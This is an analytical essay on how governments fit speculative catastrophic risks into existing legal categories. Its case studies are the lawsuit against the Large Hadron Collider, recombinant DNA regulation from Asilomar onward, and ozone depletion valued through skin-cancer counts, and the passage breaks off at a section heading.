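# How speculative catastrophic risks are fitted into existing administrative categories, and what is lost

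## What it means to put a new risk in an old category

Governments deal with most dangers through laws and agencies created for familiar ones, such as fire, poison, infectious disease and bad drugs. When scientists or campaigners warn of something new and far larger, officials usually have to describe it as one of these familiar dangers before they can act. That description covers only part of the original worry.

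In an extreme case from 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, two residents of Hawaii, sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that CERN, the European nuclear research organisation, had built near Geneva. They feared that its collisions might convert the Earth into a lump of exotic matter called a strangelet, create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet, or start a runaway reaction through a particle called a magnetic monopole. No American statute deals with the risk that a physics experiment will destroy the planet, so they argued that the US agencies that had helped to pay for the collider had to prepare an environmental impact statement, the report that the National Environmental Policy Act requires before any "major Federal action" with significant effects on the environment.

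The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), dismissed the case largely because the U.S. share of the collider's construction cost was small. The United States had paid $531 million of $5.84 billion, about 9 percent, and earlier courts had found no major federal action where the federal share was 10, 6 and 1.6 percent. The United States also had no vote on CERN's council. Without a major federal action the court had no jurisdiction, so the judge did not have to decide whether the collider was safe. An appeal court agreed in 2010. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) quotes the judges' finding that the alleged injury, "destruction of the earth", was "in no way attributable" to the missing statement. Cold Facts reproduces another line of the ruling: "Speculative fear of future harm does not constitute an injury in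 fact".

The fear was almost certainly baseless. CERN's own safety review had found no grounds for concern, and the collider has since run for years. But the US share of the cost and the seats on the council would have been the same if the fear had been justified. Even if the United States had paid for half the collider, the most the plaintiffs could have won under this statute was a report and a delay while it was written.

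The end of the world by particle collision is a *speculative catastrophic risk*, meaning a possible very large harm that has not happened and whose probability nobody can estimate from past cases. "Speculative" refers only to the missing record, not to the quality of the theory behind the fear. An *administrative category* is a class of problem that a law or agency already recognises, such as carcinogens or federal projects that need an impact statement. Each category has its own powers, evidence rules and measures of success. *Recasting* means restating a new risk as a member of an existing administrative category, as Sancho and Wagner tried to do.

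### What a category supplies

Suppose an official in an environment agency reads the papers on a new industrial process and becomes convinced that it has some small chance of killing a large part of the population. What can she do about it when she is next at work?

She first needs legal authority, because an agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. The Hawaii court began its analysis by applying the same rule to courts. If the process releases a pollutant that the law covers, she can demand data, send inspectors and impose fines. Otherwise, she can write to the company, but it doesn't have to comply.

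The official also needs some agency to be responsible for the problem. When a danger falls between agencies, each can truthfully say it isn't responsible and refer the problem to another. In the collider case, the Department of Energy had paid for magnets and detectors and the National Science Foundation had paid for detectors, but neither controlled the machine. Putting a risk in a category settles which agency is responsible for it. That responsibility brings a budget, because legislatures vote money for stated purposes. The official cannot hire a toxicologist for a purpose the budget doesn't mention.

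The category also determines who bears the burden of proof. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski points out in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that American law bans new medicines and nuclear reactors until the regulator deems them safe enough. In much other American regulation, the government must first demonstrate a hazard. The same uncertainty therefore counts against the manufacturer in one category and against the regulator in another. When a harm has no past cases, little about it is certain, so the burden of proof can decide the outcome before anyone looks at the evidence.

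Last, a category comes with a measure of success. This matters a good deal for catastrophes because a disaster that never happens looks the same whether an office prevented it or it was never coming. The office therefore cannot cite its absence when the legislature asks what the money bought, but it can report the category's measure, such as tonnes of emissions cut or laboratories inspected. The office will then tend to work on improving that number, which may not closely track the original danger.

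The official could instead ask for a new law, but she would have to persuade a legislature to spend money and restrict an industry over a danger that has no victims yet, which may take years. Recasting appeals to her because the powers already exist.

### A price or a limit

New risks most often end up in one of two places, and the logic of the two differs.

In economics, an *externality* is a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it. The price of the activity does not include that cost, so people do too much of it. The standard remedy is to add the missing cost to the price. If a factory's smoke does $40 of damage per tonne, the government charges the factory $40 per tonne. The factory then eliminates every tonne it can for less than $40 and pays for the rest. On this view, the remaining smoke is the right amount, because its benefits exceed its full cost.

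When a risk is treated as a *safety problem*, the regulator sets an accepted level of danger, such as a dose or a failure rate, and forbids anything worse. A company cannot pay to exceed the limit and owes nothing if it stays below it. Whether the rule applies usually depends on a *threshold*, which is a number or a listed item. Thresholds look more scientific than they are. For example, American regulators settled on a factor of one hundred when they used animal studies to estimate how much of a suspected carcinogen people could safely eat. Kaminski, who takes the example from the legal historian William Boyd, classes that factor as a policy decision expressed as a number.

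Neither charges nor limits were designed for catastrophes. A charge requires an estimate of damage per unit, and it works best where each unit adds a little harm. It is also unclear how a company could be billed for the loss of a country, since its assets would run out almost at once. A limit requires a level of danger that people will tolerate and a way to test whether a product exceeds it. If the catastrophe has never happened, the test has to measure a proxy for it.

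In practice the two approaches mix. American agencies commonly subject their safety rules to cost-benefit analysis, so a rule that begins as a limit still has to pass that test.

### Lives and years in the sum

To do that sum, regulators need a dollar figure for each expected death avoided, called the *value of a statistical life*. Economists derive it from what people pay for small reductions in risk, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous work, rather than by pricing any one person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a figure of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012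 was $9.1 million; the department raises it as prices and real incomes rise.

The other ingredient is *discounting*, which gives future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. At a yearly rate r, a benefit that arrives in t years counts for 1/(1 + r)^t of its face value. The usual justification is that money invested today grows, so a smaller sum now can buy the same benefit later.

Now take a rule that would remove a one-in-a-million chance of an event, fifty years from now, that kills 100 million people. The expected number of deaths avoided is

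10^-6 × 10^8 = 100,

and at $14.2 million each they come to $1.42 billion. Discounted over fifty years at 3 percent, that shrinks to about $324 million. At 7 percent it is $48 million, and at 2 percent $528 million. (The sum ignores the likelihood that richer people in fifty years' time would pay more for their safety, which would push all three figures up.)

Suppose the rule costs $400 million. It passes at a discount rate of 2 percent and fails at 3 or 7 percent. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions to agencies on cost-benefit analyses, used 3 and 7 percent from 2003. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that a 2023 revision replaced them with a single rate of 2 percent. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, and the budget office rescinded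 it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text. Our imaginary rule would have failed, passed and failed again within about a year, even though nobody had learned anything new about the danger.

The probability is a bigger problem than the discount rate. The discount rate changes the answer by a factor of eleven, but the probability can change it by almost any factor, and the one-in-a-million figure above is made up. If one expert puts the chance at one in a thousand and another at one in a billion, then at a 3 percent discount rate the benefit is either $324 billion or $324,000. The method is well grounded when regulators can count something, as they could count skin cancers when they did this kind of calculation for ozone loss, but otherwise the result mostly reflects the probability they guessed.

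It is also unclear what the value of a statistical life means at this scale. Multiplying $14.2 million by the number of people alive gives roughly a thousand times the world's yearly output. Nobody could pay that, so the total can hardly describe what people would pay. The $14.2 million figure comes from trades over small personal risks, and applying it to the death of a whole society is an extrapolation that cannot be checked against wage data.

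An agency may respond to uncertainty by leaving a harm out of its cost-benefit calculation, even when the harm is well studied. Decades of research connect fine soot and ground-level ozone, a part of smog, with disease and early death. Yet in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on power-plant turbines that put no dollar value on the health gains from reducing these pollutants. Its 2024 proposal had valued those gains at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The agency's stated reason was that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", a claim that Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes. ABC News (2026) reported that the agency will still count the emissions themselves.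 If uncertainty is enough to exclude the health effects of such well-studied pollutants, a harm with no past cases is unlikely to be included.

### Policy baggage

Kaminski's article examines how lawmakers in the United States and the European Union had begun to govern artificial intelligence through risk regulation, which tries to reduce the harms of complex technology, usually in advance and across whole populations. She argues that calling a harm a "risk" is already a policy choice, since legislators could instead have banned the technology or left injured people to sue. When they borrow the tools of risk regulation from environmental or product law, they also import the practices and failings that developed with those tools, which she calls "policy baggage".

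Part of the baggage of risk regulation is the assumption that people will use the technology. Kaminski borrows the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's term "techno-correctionist" for the tendency to fix a system so that it can be used, without asking whether it should be. Her example is NarxCare, software that scores American patients on their risk of opioid overdose. Critics have found that such programs flag cancer patients, who see many specialists, as people shopping for drugs. Kaminski observes that hardly anyone proposes abolishing these programs, although they might not work. She argues more strongly in *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, her shorter account for Lawfare, that choosing risk regulation means choosing to build and use AI systems in the first place.

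Risk regulation also has trouble with harms that people cannot count or do not agree on. Two lawyers may accept every fact about a hiring program and still disagree about whether it discriminates, because one asks whether it treated applicants alike and the other asks whether it kept a disadvantaged group down. The draft EU AI Act would have required developers to test their systems against "preliminarily defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Kaminski questions how anyone could do that for dignity or autonomy. Somebody will pick a number anyway, and a political choice will then look like a technical one. Wendy Wagner, who studied the regulation of toxic chemicals, called this the "science charade".

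Kaminski writes mainly about discrimination and privacy, and only part of her argument carries over well to catastrophe. Her point about contested values fits poorly, because almost nobody disputes that 100 million deaths would be a harm; people dispute whether it could happen. Her point about quantification applies much better. She cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber's observation that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose job is to deal with large harms, refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. She adds that complex systems tend to produce many tiny failures and a few enormous ones (a pattern known as a fat tail), so the events hardest to measure may also matter most.

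She also complains that risk regulation seldom compensates victims and so loses the information that lawsuits produce. For catastrophes, this seems to me the weakest of her complaints.

 Lawsuits follow injuries, and after a large enough injury there may be no solvent defendant and no working court.

The word "risk" also doesn't determine which regulatory tools will be used. Kaminski distinguishes four traditions. American agencies built a heavily quantitative one between the 1960s and the 1980s, in which officials must measure a harm before they regulate it. The environmental impact statement belongs to a tradition of public disclosure. British governments developed a method of ranking firms by risk and sending inspectors to the riskiest. Companies have internal risk management, which regulators may encourage or supervise. A legislator who promises to "manage the risk" of a new technology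 could mean any of these, and they place very different demands on the people who build it.

The reply to Kaminski is that familiar tools are tested and governments can enforce them. She grants much of this herself, noting that regulation in advance avoids the need to prove afterwards who caused what, can draw on an agency's expertise, and can change a design before the product hurts anyone. She also allows that risk regulation may be a "good-enough fit" for AI and is arguably well suited to precautions against catastrophe. The rules for medicines and reactors also show that an old category can be strict.

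The collider case also supports the reply, because it shows that a description of a danger, however well it fits, is of no use in a court that has no power to apply it. Besides the impact statement, Sancho and Wagner invoked the European precautionary principle, which holds that governments should try to prevent serious harm even while the science is uncertain. That principle was much closer to what they feared. The judge rejected the argument at the hearing because the principle was not part of American law.

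A rule can be "tested" for effectiveness or only for enforceability, though. Car safety rules have been tested for effectiveness, because regulators can watch the number of deaths fall. A rule borrowed for an unprecedented catastrophe has been tested only for enforceability, meaning that companies know how to comply with it and judges know how to apply it. Nobody knows whether it would stop the catastrophe, and years of smooth operation may reveal very little about that.

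### Three claims about loss

Critics of recasting often run three claims together, and each needs its own evidence.

The mildest claim is that the new description left something out. A reader can check this by comparing the original warning with the statute, rule or budget that followed. The claim is nearly always true, since every category leaves something out. In the collider case, the new description left out the strangelets entirely, and the outcome depended only on percentages and council seats.

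A stronger claim is that the omission changed priorities, so that officials spent money differently, wrote a weaker rule or ignored a danger they would otherwise have addressed. The documents alone are not enough to establish this. The $670 million is clearly missing from the EPA's turbine rule, but the agency may have dropped the figure and therefore seen less reason for strict limits, or it may have already decided how strict to be and dropped the figure because it was inconvenient. In the second case, the agency's priorities shaped the description, so a better description would not have changed them.

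The strongest claim is that the changed priorities led to more deaths or a higher chance of catastrophe. This does not follow from the other two claims, because a measure against the harm that officials counted may also reduce the harm they left out if both have the same cause. Officials may also neglect a danger that turns out not to exist, as they very probably did with the collider.

Claims about priorities and outcomes both need a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The fair comparison is with whatever was likely at the time, though critics tend to compare the recast rule with a law aimed directly at the catastrophe, and defenders compare it with no rule at all. For a danger without victims, budget or responsible office, the likely alternative was often no action. But a recast rule can also take the place of a better one if it leads legislators to believe that somebody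 is already handling the problem. Evidence that can help tell these situations apart includes bills that failed, governments that chose a different category for the same danger, and what officials did before they had any category for it.

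## Gene splicing as a laboratory safety problem

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one species and splice it into the DNA of another, so that a bacterium could carry genes from a virus or a frog. They called the result *recombinant DNA*. Some of the technique's developers feared that it might start epidemics, spread cancer or open the way to redesigning human beings. By the summer of 1976 the US government had a detailed policy on recombinant DNA, nearly all of it about keeping bacteria inside laboratories.

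### How the worry narrowed

The dispute over gene splicing began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object that escaped bacteria might carry tumour genes into people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg consulted colleagues and shelved that part of the work. Donald Fredrickson knew the affair well because during the dispute he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

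People worried about more than infection. *An Absolute Good?* (Distillations, 2025) reports that Janet Mertz, the graduate student who was to do the experiment, also feared that success would be a step toward eugenics. At a summer school in Sicily that year, students argued with Berg until midnight about human engineering and the control of behaviour. According to a journalist quoted in Cobb's *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025), Berg "would have preferred to discuss the problem in terms of health hazards".

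Berg's preference won, and it had practical advantages. Peterson (2010) points out in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that laboratory workers would be the first people exposed to any dangerous organism, and that keeping experiments small and in closed rooms would limit the harm. The government also had mandatory safety standards for research on tumour viruses and radioactive materials, so officials already knew how to handle a hazardous laboratory.

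In June 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that a single enzyme now made splicing easy. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. Berg led the committee that followed, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to pause two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. The signatories also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists everywhere observed the pause.

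The choice of NIH to oversee gene splicing did much to define it as a laboratory safety problem. NIH regulated no industry and had no inspectors for factories or farms. Its power over scientists was that it could take away their grants.

### Matching the hazard to the room

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had chosen the guest list. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained what might happen if an experiment hurt someone. One of them, Roger Dworkin, suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over recombinant DNA, through the agency that regulates workplace safety. According to Fredrickson, this prospect worried the scientists for the rest of the discussion and made them more determined to finish the job themselves. Workplace safety was therefore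 already available as a second category, with compulsory rules and government inspectors, and part of the appeal of writing guidelines was to avoid being placed in it.

The organisers sat up that night drafting. Their principle, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set it out, was that the strictness of containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. They described four levels:

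| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that seem unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened host bacteria |
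| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested weakened hosts |

Most of these containment rules came from existing practice. The minimal level followed the routine of hospital microbiology laboratories, and the high level described buildings already designed for the most infectious known germs. The newer element was what the scientists called biological containment, the use of bacteria and viruses weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, pressed for it at the meeting, and the organisers thought it could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

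The scheme sorted experiments by their resemblance to known dangers. Copying random pieces of monkey DNA in bacteria required moderate containment and weakened hosts, because the DNA of warm-blooded animals might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. The same experiment with frog DNA required only low containment and the safest host available, unless the frog made a known toxin. Nobody had measured either risk, and Berg and colleagues admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and called the rankings interim.

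They also said that some experiments should wait, including work with DNA from highly dangerous germs, work with toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture whose product might harm people, animals or plants. On the last day, participants approved the provisional text by a show of hands, with four or five opposed. The following day, NIH's new advisory committee held its first meeting and adopted the text as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

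### What the organisers set aside

On the eve of the meeting, one of its working groups wrote that "perhaps the greatest potential for biohazards" lay in military uses, and asked for an international treaty to ban them. David Baltimore, opening the conference for the organisers, said it was obvious that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare". He then said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. Cobb takes these remarks from Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994), a history of American and British policy on genetic engineering.

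On the last morning, someone asked what had happened to the working group's paragraph. Baltimore replied that leaving it out "was a conscious decision", because participants disagreed over whether forbidding research violated the freedom of inquiry. As a compromise, Berg proposed declaring that there were experiments nobody should do "irrespective of the type of containment available today". The working group had objected to the purpose of certain experiments, but Berg's wording in effect changed this into an objection that the available containment was not yet good enough.

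The organisers also set aside the ethics of altering human beings. Berg and Singer, two of the five, later confirmed that this was deliberate, writing that there was too little time and that it was premature to debate uses that were "so speculative and certainly not imminent". That is a fair description of human genetic engineering in 1975 but a poor one of weapons, which Baltimore had on the first morning called an obvious use of the technique.

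The organisers mentioned industry in one sentence of the final text, warning that in the longer term "serious problems may arise in the large scale application of this methodology" in industry, medicine and agriculture. They added that research might show many of the hazards to be smaller than feared, and they wanted studies of how engineered organisms survive and infect before any large-scale use. But apart from the ten-litre threshold, they proposed no rules for factories or fields and did not say who should write them.

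Commercial use of gene splicing was closer than the phrase "longer term" suggests. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause and three months before the meeting. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Berg knew about the filing. Herbert Boyer, one of the two inventors, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

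### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

NIH published its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They kept the four levels of physical containment, labeled P1 to P4, and added grades of biological containment. They also banned a short list of experiments, including the deliberate release of any engineered organism into the environment.

The guidelines bound scientists because the scientists wanted grants. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this worked well enough in the 1970s, since federal agencies paid for most of the research. But NIH could not enforce the guidelines on a company that used its own money. Genentech and the drug firm Eli Lilly later voluntarily submitted plans to the committee for review. Compliance was imperfect even in universities. Yi mentions that a team at the University of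 California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

Meanwhile, reassuring evidence about accidents was accumulating. Most experiments used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that survives poorly outside the laboratory. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists dismissed the idea that K-12 could become a serious epidemic germ. By February 1978 Berg had counted more than 250 studies with "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of that year, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

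Accounts differ on whether the guidelines then became voluntary. According to Distillations, they did so in 1981. Walters, who was on the committee, writes that some of the Asilomar organisers supported a proposal to make them voluntary, but that Fredrickson and the committee's chairman rejected it in favour of further relaxation. His account fits Fredrickson's remark in 1991 that parts of the original consensus still governed American research. Either way, by about 1982 the committee had largely finished the task it was given at Asilomar, and local institutions handled most of what remained.

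Walters estimates that the harm was at most a two- or three-year delay to the research. Fredrickson was more critical and thought the first restrictions had made it harder to find out how large the risks were, because they held up the experiments that would have shown it.

### Cambridge takes a vote

Critics had complained from the start about who was deciding. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, argued in an open letter to the Asilomar conference that molecular biologists were not "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". The group wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. Attendees never formally discussed the letter, and Brenner later said that most people read it and threw it away.

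The group found a more receptive audience in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, enjoyed fighting with Harvard and talked to reporters about Frankenstein. A public hearing in June 1976 ran until one in the morning, and two weeks later the city council voted for a three-month halt to the experiments. It also set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories, held a debate between Nobel laureates and heard more than 100 hours of testimony.

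The board recommended essentially the NIH guidelines, and the council made them city law. The only real change was that the rules now applied to everyone in the city, including companies that took no federal money. If the scientists had imposed a narrow question on a public that cared about something else, it should have shown here.

Congress considered going further. By 1978 members had introduced 16 bills. Senator Edward Kennedy's would have created a national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Berg and many colleagues lobbied hard against such measures. Kennedy gave up on his bill, and the others lost support too as the feared accidents did not happen.

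Britain put genetic engineering under its law on health and safety at work, the kind of category that had alarmed the scientists at Asilomar, and trade unions had seats on the advisory body. Yet Britain relaxed its rules at roughly the same time as the United States, so it seems to have mattered little for the safety of laboratory work who sat on the committee or which law they used. The choice of category made more difference to whether industry was covered. From 1978 British companies had to notify the authorities of their experiments, a requirement American companies did not face.

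Wright objects that some questions were never put to any committee. In a recent email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, she calls Asilomar "an inherently political event", designed to support an existing decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. She argues that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because those questions would have put the arrangement in doubt. Berg's group had asked NIH for guidelines seven months before the meeting, and the NIH committee was ready to act the day after it. These dates fit Wright's account, but they also fit the organisers', because people who sincerely thought accidents were the most urgent problem would have gone to NIH first. Baltimore's explanation on the last morning suggests a less calculated reason than either account: the participants could not agree about weapons, and Berg needed a text by lunchtime.

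### Old laws for new organisms

By the early 1980s companies and universities wanted to put engineered organisms into fields, where air locks could not contain them. In 1983 NIH approved a plan by Steven Lindow, a plant scientist at Berkeley, to spray potatoes with bacteria from which he had removed a gene that helps frost form. Opponents sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, the statute later used against the Large Hadron Collider. Unlike the collider case, this one plainly involved a federal action, and in 1984 a judge stopped the test because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. Researchers finally sprayed such bacteria in 1987, after the EPA had reviewed them as a pesticide.

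In June 1986, the Reagan White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which concluded that existing laws were enough because the danger of an organism depends on what it is and what people do with it, rather than on the technique that produced it. The Department of Agriculture regulated engineered plants under laws against plant pests. The EPA regulated microbes, either as pesticides or as "new chemical substances" under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The Food and Drug Administration regulated food and medicines, and eventually animals. In 2015 it approved a fast-growing engineered salmon by treating the inserted DNA as a veterinary drug.

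The fit was worst for plants. A plant pest is an organism that injures plants, and a maize plant that tolerates weedkiller does not injure other plants. Under a 1987 rule, the department required permission for field trials of an engineered plant if the plant itself, the source of the new DNA or the organism used to carry it in was on a list of plant pests, or if officials had some other reason to suspect the plant was a pest. The rule covered nearly all engineered plants, but only because researchers usually inserted genes with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants.

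Two lawn grasses show what happened when the habit changed. The first was a creeping bentgrass for golf courses that the garden company Scotts developed with Monsanto to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. It contained DNA from *Agrobacterium*, so the rule applied. During field trials in Oregon in 2003, wind carried seed out of the test area, and EPA scientists found that pollen had spread the gene as far as 21 kilometres. In 2007 Scotts agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty for failing to contain the trials.

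Scotts then made a Kentucky bluegrass with the same kind of weedkiller tolerance, using DNA from thale cress, rice and maize. It inserted the DNA with a gene gun, so the process involved no plant pest. In July 2011 the department told the company that the rule did not cover the grass. Bluegrass, like bentgrass, is a perennial that spreads pollen on the wind. The two grasses therefore raised much the same concern about escape, but only the bentgrass needed a permit with conditions that its maker could be fined for breaking.

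The department also had power over noxious weeds, and opponents asked it to use that power on the bluegrass. It reviewed the grass and declined, concluding that Kentucky bluegrass was not a serious enough weed with or without the new gene. Officials thus considered the danger once, on request, whereas they had routinely supervised the bentgrass trials.

Berg and Singer, two of the Asilomar organisers, had the opposite complaint. They thought it indefensible that a crop with one known genetic change faced stricter rules than a conventionally bred crop with many unknown ones. The plant-pest test is hard to defend against either complaint, because an official can learn very little about what a plant will do from whether it contains pest DNA.

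In 2020 the department replaced its test of whether a plant contained DNA from a pest with a rule under which officials would look at the plant and its new trait. The rule exempted many plants with changes that ordinary breeding could have produced. Environmental and farming groups sued, and in December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down, finding that the department had not justified the exemptions. The decision revived the older rule. White House revisions of the framework in 1992 and 2017 had clarified the agencies' roles without changing the underlying statutes, so the department was using the pest DNA test again at the start of 2026.

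### What the safe record tested

Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had carried out "literally millions of experiments" without incident, and that nobody had documented any hazard to public health. This record is the best argument for limiting the question to laboratory safety. Microbiologists could test whether E. coli K-12 survives in the gut, and when the results were reassuring, NIH relaxed the rules in steps. Neither would have been possible if the guidelines had depended on deciding whether people should redesign life.

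Containment alone probably does not explain why the experiments were safe. NIH moved nearly all of them to the lowest containment level in 1980, and pupils in good high schools now do some of them. If ordinary gene splicing were dangerous, the harm should have become apparent after the rules were relaxed.

The number of safe experiments is weaker evidence than it seems, though. If *n* similar and independent trials pass without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Three million safe experiments would rule out a rate much above one in a million. If those experiments were spread over twenty years, that rate would still allow an accident about every seven years, which would be far too often if each were a catastrophe. Biology gives stronger reassurance, because K-12 is feeble and different species exchange genes in nature.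 That evidence applies to common experiments with weakened hosts, but much less to work intended to make a dangerous germ more dangerous, for which governments later wrote separate rules.

No laboratory accident rate, high or low, could have answered the questions that the Asilomar organisers set aside. Science for the People's *Decoding Biotechnology* (May 1985) had articles on biological warfare, Lindow's frost bacteria and human embryos, which were roughly the topics missing from Asilomar. Each had by then become a practical problem or was about to.

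Human use was the first of the postponed questions to come up. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without authorisation. NIH found that he had broken both its guidelines and the rules on human subjects, and it cut his funding. The advisory committee then took up human gene transfer and reviewed proposals in public, and the first authorised trial followed in 1990. The delay did limited damage here because rules on human subjects already existed and the committee could take on the new work, which supports Berg and Singer's view that the subject could wait.

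The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the Asilomar conference, and in 1980 its members confirmed that its ban covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. But Cobb notes that the Soviet Union, a party to the treaty, had started a secret programme to make such weapons before the conference met. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and on the last day their spokesman told the conference that the scientific community could still be united in a politically divided world.

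A paragraph against weapons in the Asilomar statement would hardly have stopped a government that was prepared to break a treaty, and insisting on it might have undone the organisers' agreement on everything else. The organisers could still have handled weapons and industry in 1975 as they had handled laboratory accidents in 1974, by naming an agency and asking it to act. This would not have required them to settle either question, but they named no agency for either.

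## Ozone loss as a skin cancer problem

In the summer of 1974, the chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that the gases in hairspray could damage the ozone layer, which sits high in the atmosphere and absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. A large loss of ozone would endanger crops and ocean life as well as people. But when the Reagan administration argued over the danger in 1987, its economists measured it almost entirely by the number of Americans who would die of skin cancer.

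### A theory without a measurement

The gases were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Manufacturers liked them because they were cheap, nontoxic and reacted with almost nothing. For the same reason a CFC molecule can last for 75 to 100 years, long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks it apart and frees its chlorine. A chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

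ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom and can react with ozone again. One CFC molecule can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way. Halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, do the same with bromine.

In 1974 nobody had observed a fall in ozone levels. Aerosol makers derided the theory and, according to The Intercept (2016), paid for a speaking tour by a professor who doubted it. Official estimates of the eventual loss also changed substantially. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* gives the National Academy of Sciences' 1979 estimate as 16.5 percent, and by 1984 the academy had cut it to between 2 and 4 percent. The United States still banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 because substitutes were available, but it did not restrict CFCs in refrigeration, foam or solvents.

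Ozone measurements still disagreed in May 1987. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a folder of briefing papers for a cabinet meeting, includes the White House budget office's summary of the evidence. Most ground stations had found no trend since 1960, while satellites and a smaller set of stations showed a significant decline, mostly since 1981. Scientists had also discovered a hole over Antarctica, where 40 to 50 percent of the ozone disappeared each spring. No model had predicted the hole, and its cause was unproven.

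### How officials came to count cancers

Congress had already given EPA power over ozone in 1977, when it added a section to the Clean Air Act that let the agency restrict any chemical it could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere and thereby endanger health or welfare. EPA did not have to prove that the harm had begun, and cabinet staff noted in 1987 that this was a low threshold compared with other environmental laws. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued EPA for not using this power, and a court had ordered the agency to propose a decision by 1 December 1987.

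Ozone loss, unlike gene splicing, therefore had its own legal category. Officials turned it into a cancer problem at the next step, when they had to show that limits were worth the cost. Reagan had ordered agencies to compare the costs and benefits of every major rule, so they had to put a dollar value on protecting the ozone layer.

EPA listed many possible harms, including cataracts, weaker immune systems, smaller harvests, damage to fish and a warmer climate, but it could count only cancer cases with any confidence. Researchers expected a 2 percent loss of ozone, for example, to increase the most common skin cancer by 2.1 to 7.2 percent among men in San Francisco. For the other harms, they often had only a few laboratory experiments. The outside scientists who reviewed EPA's risk assessment thought these other risks could not be quantified, according to draft testimony in the Ronald Reagan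 Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone*.

By then American diplomats were close to a treaty. Under the draft that came out of talks in Geneva in April 1987, countries would freeze CFC production at the 1986 level, cut it by 20 percent two years later, and perhaps by a further 30 percent after that. Several parts of the administration disliked the plan. Declassified papers from the National Security Archive (2024) show that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, and officials from the commerce and agriculture departments and the budget office had begun to reopen the debate over the scientific evidence and the likely cost to American industry.

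### The memo of 15 May 1987

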